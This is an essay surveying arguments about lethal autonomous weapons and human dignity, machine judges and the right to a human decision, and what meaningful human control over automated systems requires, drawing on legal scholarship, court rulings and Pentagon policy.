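| | Only a person may judge | The target becomes data | Nobody can hold fire | No right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Forbids it | Forbids it | Demands a strong justification | Forbids it |
| Heat-seeking missile, fired at an aircraft the pilot chose | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it, since the pilot could have held fire | Allows it |
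| Artillery fired at coordinates | Allows it if somebody judged who was there | Struggles to allow it | Allows it, since the crew could refuse | Allows it if the commander's reasons count |
| Soldier who kills without reflection | Condemns him | Unclear, since he might still respond to a plea | Does not condemn him | Condemns him |
| Machine that would spare ten civilians whom soldiers would kill | Lets it advise but not fire by itself | Forbids it | May allow it | Forbids it |

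### Ten civilians

The last row is the most difficult case for defenders of the dignity objection, because civilians have dignity too. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) uses this point against what he calls prohibitionism, the view that dignity always rules out autonomous weapons.

Kahn imagines an officer in a just war who needs to capture a position. The only soldiers available would probably kill civilians, but the officer also has machines that distinguish civilians from fighters very accurately. Kahn thinks that dignity permits the officer to send the machines, because soldiers who kill civilians disregard those people's choice not to fight. If capturing the position would also prevent the enemy from committing large-scale abuses, he thinks that dignity requires the officer to send them. He reaches the same verdict when a well-disciplined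 company is available, as long as the machines are even better at distinguishing civilians from fighters.

Kahn grants that killing by machine may express contempt. If a university sends a robot to clear vermin out of a derelict building, few people object to the robot deciding which rats to kill, and using such a robot against people may suggest that they are vermin too. But he counts this as an offence against "non-basic" dignity. He says "basic" dignity takes priority, and that needlessly endangering civilians violates it by damaging their ability to live self-directed lives at all.

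Kahn admits that he asserts this ranking "rather dogmatically", and a prohibitionist need not accept it. But his conclusion is persuasive without it, because it would be very hard to explain to ten civilians why they should die so that a person rather than a machine could decide to kill the soldiers next door.

A prohibitionist might cite a German ruling that Haiden describes. The constitutional court held that the armed forces could not shoot down an airliner captured by terrorists, even to protect people on the ground, because the state would be using the passengers as a means of saving others. Dignity can therefore sometimes forbid an action that would save lives. But the state would have been killing innocent people, whereas the officer who sends the machines is aiming at soldiers whom the law already lets him kill.

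Asaro has a better answer, that the officer may not have to choose between soldiers and machines. Suppose that soldiers alone would kill twelve civilians and machines alone would kill two, but soldiers who followed the machines' advice would kill three. Insisting on human approval would then mean one more death than using machines alone, rather than ten more. This works only if there is time to take the advice. In a fight that moves too fast for that, insisting on human judgment would again mean ten more deaths, and an absolute ban is difficult to defend.

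### An opponent's advice

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, supports a ban on autonomous weapons and agrees that they compromise human dignity. But in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), she advises other opponents not to base their case on dignity.

One of her reasons is that writers disagree about what dignity is. Some treat it as a right and others as the basis of all rights. Some think humanity as a whole can have it, while the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, the main critic she discusses, thinks only individuals can. Birnbacher ties dignity to a short list of basic rights, including freedom from severe humiliation and a minimum quality of life. On his account, autonomous weapons threaten the dignity of civilians more than that of soldiers, because civilians live in dread of unpredictable attacks and usually can't leave.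 But remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread.

Sharkey also argues that autonomous weapons are not unique in violating dignity. Chemical weapons do too, and in her view so does leaving old people entirely to the care of robots. She mentions the president of KAIST, a South Korean university that faced a boycott over its weapons research, who promised to do no research "counter to human dignity". Sharkey points out that it was unclear whether this ruled out all military research or only some of it.

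She finds the dignity objection less convincing than the argument that machines cannot meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality. Relying on that argument is risky because it weakens as machines improve. The dignity objection is vaguer, but it doesn't weaken in this way.

More broadly, Sharkey suggests combining several kinds of argument. She mentions a model by Amoroso and Tamburrini that ranks objections of principle above arguments about outcomes.

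### Who is wronged?

Some arguments about dignity concern the person who dies, and others concern everyone else. In the doctoral thesis *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) argues that only the living have a special complaint.

Saxon disagrees with Asaro, pointing out that fighters have never owed their victims a reason for killing them. He adds that international courts usually treat killing and degrading treatment as separate wrongs. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity. In his view, dignity depends on how and why people are treated, not on who or what treats them.

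The court rulings are weaker evidence than they look. Judges were defining a crime that mostly concerns the abuse of prisoners, so they did not need to decide whether some ways of killing are more degrading than others. The International Criminal Court also recognises outrages against the dignity of the dead, so a victim need not be aware of an indignity to suffer it.

Saxon thinks that people who hand over the decision to kill to machines are themselves wronged. People learn good judgment by making difficult decisions and reflecting on them. If officers leave those decisions to machines, and battles become too fast for anyone to intervene, the officers will lose both the skill and the chance to use it. Heyns likewise thinks that a country's citizens lose something when machines kill in their name, because they give up a moral choice. Haiden replies that the people who launch the weapon still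 make one.

Saxon's worry about officers' judgment is plausible, but it is a prediction that an army could test, and keeping officers in practice might prevent the harm. The worry also doesn't show that the soldier who is killed has been wronged. Most people would accept a colonel's judgment getting worse if using a machine saved ten civilians.

Public attitudes might also worsen. Heyns fears that if governments can kill without any person deciding to, the world will become bleaker and people will have less hope of mercy. Haiden reports that Heyns worried in earlier work that people would come to see their enemies as vermin. Haiden thinks this is speculative, and suggests that governments could guard against it by counting the deaths their machines cause and justifying every launch.

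Haiden takes more seriously the idea that using an autonomous weapon expresses disrespect. He compares it to a newspaper sending a critic with no feeling for music to review a pianist. The pianist may feel insulted or welcome the publicity. What an act expresses depends on how people interpret it, so Haiden concludes that killing by machine does not necessarily violate dignity.

### What the best version would forbid

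Leveringhaus's argument is the easiest to defend, but it doesn't support an outright prohibition. Asaro's is the strongest of the arguments that do, provided it is combined with Heyns's comparison with the mandatory death penalty, which supplies the moral reason it lacks. Asaro's argument should apply to attacks rather than single shots, because Heyns doesn't ask for human deliberation over every release of force, and no machine-gunner deliberates over every bullet. The principle would then be that nobody should die in an attack unless a person who knew enough about the situation had judged the attack justified.

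Requiring a person to deliberately decide which people to attack would forbid sending a drone to hunt for fighters in a city all afternoon, however accurate it was. It would also forbid landmines and having a tired officer approve a new target every few seconds. The Phalanx could still shoot down missiles, since that violates no one's dignity. A commander could also release an autonomous weapon for two minutes over a trench that her scouts were watching, because she would have decided to attack the people in it.

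The Harpy is a harder case because people operate the radars it attacks. The longer and more widely it searches, the less anyone can claim to have decided to attack the crew it finds. The principle would allow the Harpy but limit how far it could fly and for how long.

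## Judging people: reasons, a hearing and the right to a human decision

A court has time to hear a defendant before sentencing them and to explain its decision afterwards. An army attacking an enemy position can seldom do either. So a defendant who gets the right sentence from a machine may still lose something that soldiers in battle never had. The loss might be of reasons that actually produced the decision, a hearing before someone who can understand, mercy when the rules are too harsh, or a judge who could one day be in the defendant's place.

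*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021) uses an invented case in an experiment on machine judges. John Smith, a 25-year-old who has been out of work for a year, robs a bank. He brings his target-shooting gun, not intending to use it, and waves it at the cashier to hurry her up. He doesn't know that she is in poor health, and she dies of a heart attack. He pleads guilty to manslaughter, for which his state's guidelines allow 5 to 15 years in prison. The sentence has to reflect the nature of the crime, his character and history, and any great stress he was under, but the law doesn't fix how much each should count.

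Suppose that a program gives John 11 years, and that experienced judges who read the file agree with it.

### Judges chosen by a blind test

Eugene Volokh would say that John has no good complaint. Volokh (2019) builds the argument in small steps in *Chief Justice Robots*. Courts would replace human interpreters with translation software once it was as good as they were, and lawyers would use software that wrote winning briefs. Judges would then let the same software draft their opinions. If they hardly ever had to change the drafts, they could let it decide cases, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's work once she becomes a partner.

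To find out whether a program is ready, Volokh would have it compete against, say, ten average judges. A panel of experts would read everybody's opinions without knowing who or what wrote them. The program would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average judge's did. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Experts who are persuaded by an opinion believe that its result is correct.
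2. So if a program persuades them as often as judges do, they believe it is right as often.
3. People have no better way of choosing human judges than trusting somebody's assessment of their judgment.
4. So people should accept the program as a judge, however it works inside.

Volokh adds that the program must write opinions and not just announce results, that its makers must protect it from hackers, and that in America it would need a constitutional amendment. Fact-finding needs a different test, in which the program watches recorded testimony and the testers already know who was lying.

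In 2019 he thought a program might never be able to write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity. Language models now can. But when Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with federal judges, they counted correct answers and did not ask a blind panel which opinions were persuasive.

Step 1 is less reliable when the writer is very good. A brilliant advocate could write one opinion giving John 6 years and another giving him 14, and a panel that saw only one of them might be persuaded by whichever one it saw. Volokh would have the program compare the best arguments for each result and choose the most persuasive, but persuasiveness depends on the writing as well as the merits. Showing the panel the best opinion for the other side too would help, but the experts would still miss any fault they weren't clever enough to see. Volokh replies that people who choose human judges have the same limitation.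 They do, but nobody selects human judges purely for their power to persuade, so those judges are less likely to be much better at persuading than at judging.

### Reasons that produced the decision

Volokh concedes that the reason the program gives for a prison sentence might not be the real one. Its opinion might say that John got 11 years largely because he took a gun to the bank, but the program would have picked the result it could best defend and then written the defence. The calculations behind its choice might make no sense to anyone. Volokh thinks human judges are in much the same position, since they often can't tell why they believed one witness and not another. Most also decline to discuss why they decided past cases as they did.

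John needs to know whether the reason is real because he may want to dispute it. If the gun added three years to his sentence, proof that it was a toy should remove some of those years. But if the program really gave him 11 years because of his postcode, that proof would only lead it to produce the same sentence with a different justification.

Somebody could check this by changing the gun to a toy in the file and running the program again. Volokh suggests a similar test for prejudice, in which the program decides the same case twice, with the witness's race changed and no memory of the first run. Nobody can reliably do this with a human judge. The test finds only the influences that somebody thinks to look for, but it could show John whether the postcode had made a difference, whereas a judge might sincerely believe that it hadn't and be wrong. John has a good claim to real reasons, and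 a machine might meet it better than a person.

De Oliveira (2026), in *The AI Judge*, argues that the reasons must also come from a human being. On this view, a court has authority to bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification for the particular case and can defend it. Statistical systems cannot supply one, however accurate they are, because they only find correlations. This is a fair description of a risk score, but less fair to a language model that can discuss the facts of a particular case. Even so, De Oliveira could still insist that somebody should have to stand by the reasons, which a program can't do because it has no reputation or career to lose if they turn out to be bad.

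### A hearing before someone who can understand

John, a defendant awaiting sentencing, wants to tell the court that he was desperate, that he never meant to hurt anyone, and that he is sorry. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, quoted by Chen and colleagues, thought judging was distinctive because it let the people affected take part by presenting evidence and arguments. He wrote that whatever destroys the meaning of their participation "destroys the integrity of adjudication itself".

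One purpose of a hearing is to catch mistakes. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. The background check never asked Taylor anything, but a current language model could have asked whether the record was hers and changed its conclusion when she said no.

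People may also want a hearing even if it won't change the result. Huq doubts that this gives them a right to a human listener. Overworked officials may assess somebody in a few minutes, and it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger go through your failings. He mentions users of the therapy program Woebot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. He also suspects the wish for a human listener is partly habit, and that the next generation may not share it.

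He is probably right about welfare offices, where plenty of people would rather explain their debts to a machine. John's position is different because he wants to apologise, which he has to do to somebody, and he owes an apology most to the cashier's family. They could be in the courtroom whether a judge or a program decided the sentence. But if John typed his statement into a computer in his cell, he couldn't face them and they couldn't answer him. This is a strong reason to hold hearings in public, with people present, but a weaker reason to keep a human judge.

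It is harder to say what John would gain from a judge who understood him. Understanding could mean giving his year without work the right weight, which a panel can test by reading the program's opinions. It could also mean knowing what such a year is like, but many judges don't know that either. A judge could at least try to imagine it, and John might value the attempt even if it didn't change his sentence. But he could hardly demand it as a right, because no court can check whether a judge has tried.

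### Mercy when the rule is too harsh

Suppose John had dropped the money when the cashier collapsed, called an ambulance and held her hand until the police came. The guidelines would still require at least 5 years, and many people would think that too long. Perhaps the legislature never imagined a robber who stayed to help, in which case a shorter sentence would correct the rule. Or perhaps he deserves the 5 years and the court should show mercy by giving him fewer.

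Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and cannot be automated, even in principle. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that people who cite judges' flaws as a reason to replace them overlook the emotional and moral side of making decisions about people.

Volokh replies that the expert panel could be asked to pick the wisest and most compassionate decisions as well as the most legally correct. John needs a compassionate judgment, which does not have to come from a compassionate judge.

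This is a good answer where the rule needs correcting, because a program can detect that a case is unlike the ones the legislature had in mind. It is less convincing about mercy. A program that took two years off for every defendant who showed a certain kind of remorse would be applying a milder rule, and lawyers would soon teach their clients to show it. But a judge known to be lenient when defendants apologize in tears is also applying a milder rule, which lawyers can exploit in the same way. If mercy must be the free choice of a person who might have refused it, automated mercy is impossible by definition. Anyone who defines it that way would still have to explain what John had lost, since he would get out two years early either way.

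Huq argues more simply that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it can't give anyone a right to a human decision. He also notes that officials can sometimes show mercy after a machine has decided. A state could let a program set John's sentence and give a panel of citizens the power to shorten it. The state would have to make sure the panel actually read the petitions, since American pardons have become rare.

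### A judge who could be in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect objections based on machines' mistakes to "wear thin" as the technology improves, so they look for one that doesn't depend on mistakes. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged themselves. A juror who convicts a robber knows that she could one day be on trial before a jury, and this is part of what makes the verdict an act of self-government. Because a machine can't go to prison, they conclude that the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

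Their argument is an objection of principle, because making a program more accurate would not make it any more liable to punishment. It also explains why most of us would not want juries made up of nobles, however wise and fair, in a country that exempted nobles from the criminal law.

*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role-reversibility is valuable for what it achieves, and that a society with AI judges might achieve the same things in other ways. A jury of nobles, for example, is worrying because the nobles could make the law harsh for everyone else without suffering under it themselves. A program has no class of its own to protect. The officials who set its standards might want to protect theirs, but the program could sentence them too, which gives them a reason to make it fair.

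That reason may be weak, since few officials expect to be tried for robbing a bank. But few judges expect it either, so a human judge gives John role-reversibility only in theory. Twelve people picked at random from his town are more likely to include somebody who has been unemployed and desperate. The argument is therefore a better case for juries than for judges, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do use the criminal jury as their main example. But John, like most convicted defendants in America, pleaded guilty and so had no jury. If role-reversibility matters, plea bargains are at least as worrying as robot judges.

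### What human review would cost

Huq concludes that none of the usual justifications supports a general right to a human decision. People already design these programs and choose their data, so in practice the right would mean having a person review a case after the machine has decided it. He thinks this could do more harm than good, because reviewers make new mistakes as well as correcting old ones.

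Suppose a program refuses 1,000 claims for benefits, 100 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. Fairly good reviewers overturn 80 of the 100 wrong refusals, but also 90 of the 900 correct ones. The review therefore increases the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 110.

Huq cites studies in which probation officers made predictions of reoffending less accurate when they overrode a scoring tool. He also treats the binding federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court freed judges from them in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

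Huq accepts that disparities between judges don't prove by themselves that a system is flawed. The net number of errors can also mislead. In the benefits example, the review helps 80 people who were entitled to benefits but also pays 90 who weren't. Anyone who thinks that wrongly refusing a claim is even slightly worse than wrongly paying one should want the review. Criminal courts go much further, and would let several guilty people go free to avoid convicting an innocent one. Bail is more difficult, because the 90 would be people wrongly released, and one of them might commit a violent crime that jail would have prevented.

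Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the program must not rely on flawed data and must meet common industry standards. John could then challenge the program if it was badly made, but he could not object merely because a program made the decision.

Huq would probably not let a program decide John's whole sentence, because somebody has to weigh how much John is to blame. He thought machines were unsuited to decisions with an ethical element and would remain so for the foreseeable future. On his view, a program might predict whether John will rob another bank, while a judge decides what John deserves. Volokh would let the program do both if its opinions passed the test. They disagree mainly about what machines can do. Huq had in mind tools that predict outcomes from past records. A language model can at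 least produce arguments about blame, so his reason for keeping the judge is weaker than it was in 2020.

### Do people find machine judges fair?

Public opinion may affect whether a right to a human decision becomes law. Shany (2023) found that campaigners and lawmakers have relied on broad political support, as well as moral claims and an analysis of the problem, to justify new human rights.

Chen and colleagues gave each of their American participants one story about John, who was asking for a refund on a damaged camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for bank robbery. His request was always denied. The decision came from either a person or an algorithm, both described as highly competent, and John either had a hearing or didn't. It was also either easy or impossible to work out how much each factor had counted in the decision. Participants then rated the fairness of the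 procedure from 1 to 7.

| Change in the story | First study (1,710 people, all three cases) | Second study (5,086 people, bail only) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Decision people could follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People rated the algorithm as less fair, by a little under a tenth of the scale. The gap was 0.35 points for the camera and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence, but the difference between these two gaps could easily be due to chance.

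In the second study, combining a hearing with a decision people could understand raised the fairness rating by almost exactly as much as the algorithm lowered it, so an algorithm with both seemed about as fair as a human judge with neither. Chen and colleagues conclude that courts could offset the gap by giving people better procedure before a machine than they now get before a person. That is encouraging if using a machine makes hearings affordable, but people would still prefer a human judge who offered the same hearing and clarity. A hearing also seemed to raise the rating slightly less for the algorithm (0.23 points) than for a human judge (0.36 points), though this difference too may be due to chance.

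Chen and colleagues also asked why people preferred the human judge. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. The judge's understanding of John's perspective accounted for 12%, and John's chance to voice his arguments for only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that the team says nobody can verify. If they are roughly right, much of the public's objection is about performance and should shrink as people learn that the machines are accurate. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), which sides with Huq, predicts that people may eventually demand decisions by AI.

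The participants were reading about somebody else in 2020 and 2021, before most of them had talked to a capable language model. People who had just been sentenced by one might view the practice much more or much less favorably.

A procedure can seem fair without being fair. A judge who has taken a bribe may still listen patiently and explain his ruling well. A fair procedure can also seem unfair. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the people who then chose where to dig found far fewer of them. Residents may have felt better treated, but more of them were left with defective pipes.

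Perceived fairness still matters to a court because people seem more willing to obey the law when they think they have been treated fairly, although researchers dispute how strong this effect is. This possible effect is a reason to introduce machine judges slowly, and perhaps not at all where people would ignore their rulings. However, people's perceptions don't establish whether a particular sentence was fair.

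### Where courts now draw the line

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant challenged a sentencing judge's use of risk scores from COMPAS, a tool whose maker kept its workings secret. Wisconsin's highest court upheld the sentence but ruled that such a score "may not be considered as the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. Huq takes this to mean that a human judge must remain involved in the decision. But a judge can easily appear to follow the rule without doing so. If a judge was leaning towards probation and chose prison because of a high score, the score was the determinative factor, yet the judge can truthfully list several other factors that favoured prison.

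The judges of England and Wales have adopted a similar policy for AI in general. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, says that the courts will adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making", with strict safeguards and robust testing. It supplements the October 2025 guidance for individual judges. Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated* explains that judges remain personally responsible for whatever is produced in their name.

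If John were sentenced in London, this policy would let a program summarise his file but not sentence him. It is less clear how the policy would apply if the program drafted the sentencing remarks, including an 11-year sentence, and a busy judge read and signed them. De Oliveira would ask whether the judge's own reasoning still gives the decision its legal force. That is a better test than asking who signed, though an outsider can rarely apply it.

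Under Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits, described in AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a program would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would sign the ruling or revise it. The state hoped to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee can't study a contested case in five minutes, and one who disagreed would have to rewrite the document and trigger an investigation of the discrepancy, so agreeing would be much less work. Referees would therefore often sign rulings whose reasons came from the program.

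### When both sides choose the machine

Arbitration is a private alternative to court, in which the parties agree to accept somebody else's decision. Volokh thinks it is the natural place to try out machine judges. Two companies arguing over a late delivery may care more about getting a quick, cheap answer than about being heard by a human.

The objections to automated judgment are much weaker when two companies agree to let a machine decide their dispute. Reasons and a hearing are owed to the parties, and adults can usually give up what is owed to them. Neither company is asking for mercy. Role-reversibility also matters less, because the companies chose the procedure and nobody is going to prison. To forbid such agreements, a legislature would need a reason that didn't depend on the parties' interests, for example that courts need human rulings to develop the law. But that would also be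 a reason to restrict human arbitrators, since ordinary arbitration already takes disputes away from the courts.

Consent is more doubtful when a shop writes the contract. In the camera story that Chen and colleagues used, John had to go to arbitration because the terms of purchase, which few customers read, required it. A shop could also test several programs on a thousand of its old disputes and pick the one that ruled for shops most often, though it could never test a human arbitrator so thoroughly. Volokh suggests that consumer groups and businesses could agree on a set of test cases and approve only programs that decide them acceptably. It would also help to let customers choose between the program and a person after a dispute arises, when they know what is at stake.

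Some people can't consent to an automated decision. Divorcing parents might both prefer a program to decide who gets the house, but their agreement is not a good enough reason to let it decide where their daughter lives.

### When the alternative is no judgment

A tenant whose landlord has kept her £900 deposit may wait so long for a small-claims hearing that she gives up. Her choice is then between a machine's judgment and no judgment. She might prefer a human judge who would hear her out and give real reasons, but it is hard to see how a right to a human decision protects her when she won't get one.

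Governments have wanted to automate such cases for years. Chen and colleagues repeat a 2019 news report that Estonia was building a robot judge for claims under €7,000, but the country's justice ministry later denied having such a project. The head of England's civil courts predicts in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026) that AI will make justice quicker and cheaper, and expects lawyers and judges to use it in every aspect of their work.

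For the landlord, however, a program that rules against him is worse than the backlog, because he keeps the money if no court ever hears the case. He too is entitled to a fair procedure. A reasonable compromise would let the program decide first and let either side ask for a judge, who would consider the case afresh.

Suppose a court receives 10,000 small claims a year and its judges can hear 4,000. Without the program, the queue grows by 6,000 claims a year. If the program decides every claim and 30% go on to a judge, the judges hear 3,000 and have time to work through the backlog. If more than 40% go on, the queue grows again. Huq warns that people with money and education are more likely to appeal, so the landlord may be more likely to appeal than the tenant. Making him pay the £900 into court before the hearing would at least remove his reason to appeal only for the delay.

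A government might also stop hiring judges once it had the program, then cite the backlog as proof that the program was necessary. A law that allowed machine judgments because of a backlog should therefore set the number of judges the court must keep.

The same argument doesn't justify machine trials for people accused of crimes, even when they wait years for a trial. The tenant needs a judgment to get her money back, but a defendant in jail awaiting trial needs to get out, and the state can release him until it finds a judge to try him.

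## Keeping a person in control: what it requires and whether it works

Most proposed limits on automated decisions let a machine do much of the work as long as a person stays in control, for example a judge who signs each sentence or an officer who approves each strike. This compromise is attractive because the person might catch the machine's mistakes, answer for the outcome, and supply the human judgment that Asaro and Heyns think a target is owed. But a person who is assigned to control a machine and has the power to stop it can still have almost no influence on what it does.

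### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent through the British campaign group Article 36. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the group objected that this promise was worth little unless the government explained what kind of control it meant, and asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. For example, an officer who launches a fleet of drones at the start of a war and has no further role controls the launch but not the individual attacks.

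The phrase soon spread to the international talks on autonomous weapons, partly because people could endorse it while disagreeing about how much control was enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) complained in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that neither lawmakers nor engineers had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and tried to supply one.

In their theory of free will, the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza think that people are responsible for an action when their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps them from going outside to help a stranger knows the reason to go but cannot act on it. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on this theory by treating a machine as part of the way its users decide, and they set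 two conditions for controlling it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one condition for human control "tracking". The machine's behaviour must change when the relevant human reasons change, or when the facts that bear on those reasons change. If a commander would not attack a house with children in it, her weapon must detect children when they are there and hold fire. A machine can pass its tests without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that recognised enemy tanks by the desert behind them could score just as well in trials and then attack a tractor in the desert.

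The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the machine must understand both what it can do and that other people may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but assume that its commanders will answer for how they use it. The commanders accept this responsibility, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case meets the condition, even though everyone means well.

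A person can have meaningful control over a weapon and still use it wrongly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows her weapon can't operate within the laws of war but uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They point out that the weapon is under meaningful human control. She is a war criminal, and a court could convict her. A requirement of human control therefore can't replace rules about what people may attack.

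### A missile, a drone and a sentence

Suppose a pilot decides to attack an enemy bomber and fires a heat-seeking missile at it. The missile tracks the pilot's reason for as long as it follows that bomber. It can't respond if the bomber's crew try to surrender, but it is in the air for less than a minute, so few relevant facts are likely to change. The pilot has trained with the missile, knows that it may follow the wrong source of heat, and expects to answer for the shot. The shot therefore meets both conditions. If the pilot fires the same missile with an airliner nearby, the missile might turn towards the airliner's engines, and would then be tracking heat rather than the pilot's reason.

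A loitering drone circles over an area until it finds something that matches its target description. A commander sends one to destroy armoured vehicles before they reach a bridge, and it can search for six hours. In the third hour, the two sides agree to a ceasefire. The commander no longer has any reason to destroy the vehicles, but the drone will keep trying to find and destroy them unless somebody can reach it by radio. It fails the tracking condition even if it never misidentifies a target. The tracing condition may still be met, because a commander who understood the drone and sent it without a working radio link can fairly be asked to explain that decision.

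Suppose a program recommends prison sentences and a judge must approve each one. If the program would recommend the same sentence whether a robber's gun was real or a toy, it isn't tracking the law's reasons. A careful judge can correct for this, but if the judge approves every recommendation, the sentences don't track those reasons either. Tracing can also fail, as it did with the programmers and commanders. The company's engineers know what the program ignores but don't expect to answer for one man's 11 years in prison. The judge does, but may not know how the program works because its maker can keep this secret, as the maker of COMPAS did.

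An officer who presses a button to approve each strike can fail both conditions. He might have ten seconds to respond to a picture and a name on his screen, having approved the last 400 targets. If he would press the button whoever was in the picture, the strikes do not depend on his reasons. If nobody has told him how often the software is wrong, he doesn't understand what he is approving. Although he is in the loop, he has less control than a commander who carefully chooses where and when an attack will happen but approves no individual strikes during it.

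An army could test whether an officer is in control by planting false targets among the real ones, with a safeguard to prevent a strike, and counting how many the officer rejects. An officer who approves nearly all the false targets is not in control. Airports run a similar test by inserting fake images of guns into X-rays of real bags.

The theory does not settle whose reasons count or how reliably the machine has to respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the reasons to come from designers or legislators as well as the machine's users, and say only that people may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability. An army could therefore claim that its drone tracks the reasons of the ministry that wrote the target list. People who accept both conditions should agree about the officer with the button but may still disagree about the ceasefire case.

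### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States prefers the term "judgment" to "control". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, dates from 2012. Its current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon.

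The directive's details are more demanding than this phrase. Testing must give the department enough confidence that a weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If the weapon can't, it must break off or get input from an operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces receive them. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships, such as the Phalanx, don't need this review. The directive doesn't apply to mines. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the department could still waive some of the senior reviews, and that key terms remained ambiguous.

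Even people who explain the policy sympathetically disagree about what it requires. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying in 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the standard as requiring that commanders and operators be able to understand the system, intervene and override it. An article in War on the Rocks responds to claims like the official's by arguing that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and that people exercise their judgment when they authorise force, before anyone deploys the weapon.

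The last reading fits the text best. The directive defines autonomous weapons in the usual way, as ones that need no further human intervention, and then sets out how to get them approved. An approval process for such weapons would make no sense if an operator had to authorize every target.

The directive's wording may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a new text. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of military AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft defence bill would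 write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. This would make the phrase harder for a president to remove, but NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't explain what the judgment would look like.

### Why people approve what they should question

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. They may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning.

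If a program is right 98 times out of 100, someone who checks every answer carefully will almost always find nothing to correct, and will probably start to check less carefully. This isn't simply laziness, because reviewers have less reason to look for errors as the program makes fewer of them.

Lack of time is the most obvious cause, but reviewers may also lack independent information. NOTUS reports that early in the 2026 war in Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. An officer who checked such a target against the same data would have found no discrepancy, however long the check took.

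Authority and incentives can also discourage people from overruling a program. A junior analyst may hesitate to overrule software that a general has praised. If she rejects a target who turns out to be a fighter and later kills someone, people will ask why she overruled the computer. If she mistakenly approves a civilian as a target, she can point to the recommendation. The referees in Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits would have had a similar reason to agree with the program.

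Better information and clear authority do not guarantee a good decision, even when no AI is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Ranger platoon leader describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was approaching, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Ramos thinks that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the reports, but that a person should still decide in close combat. His account is better evidence that people can answer for their mistakes than that they make fewer of them. It also suggests that a machine could be useful for giving the person who decides a reason to hesitate.

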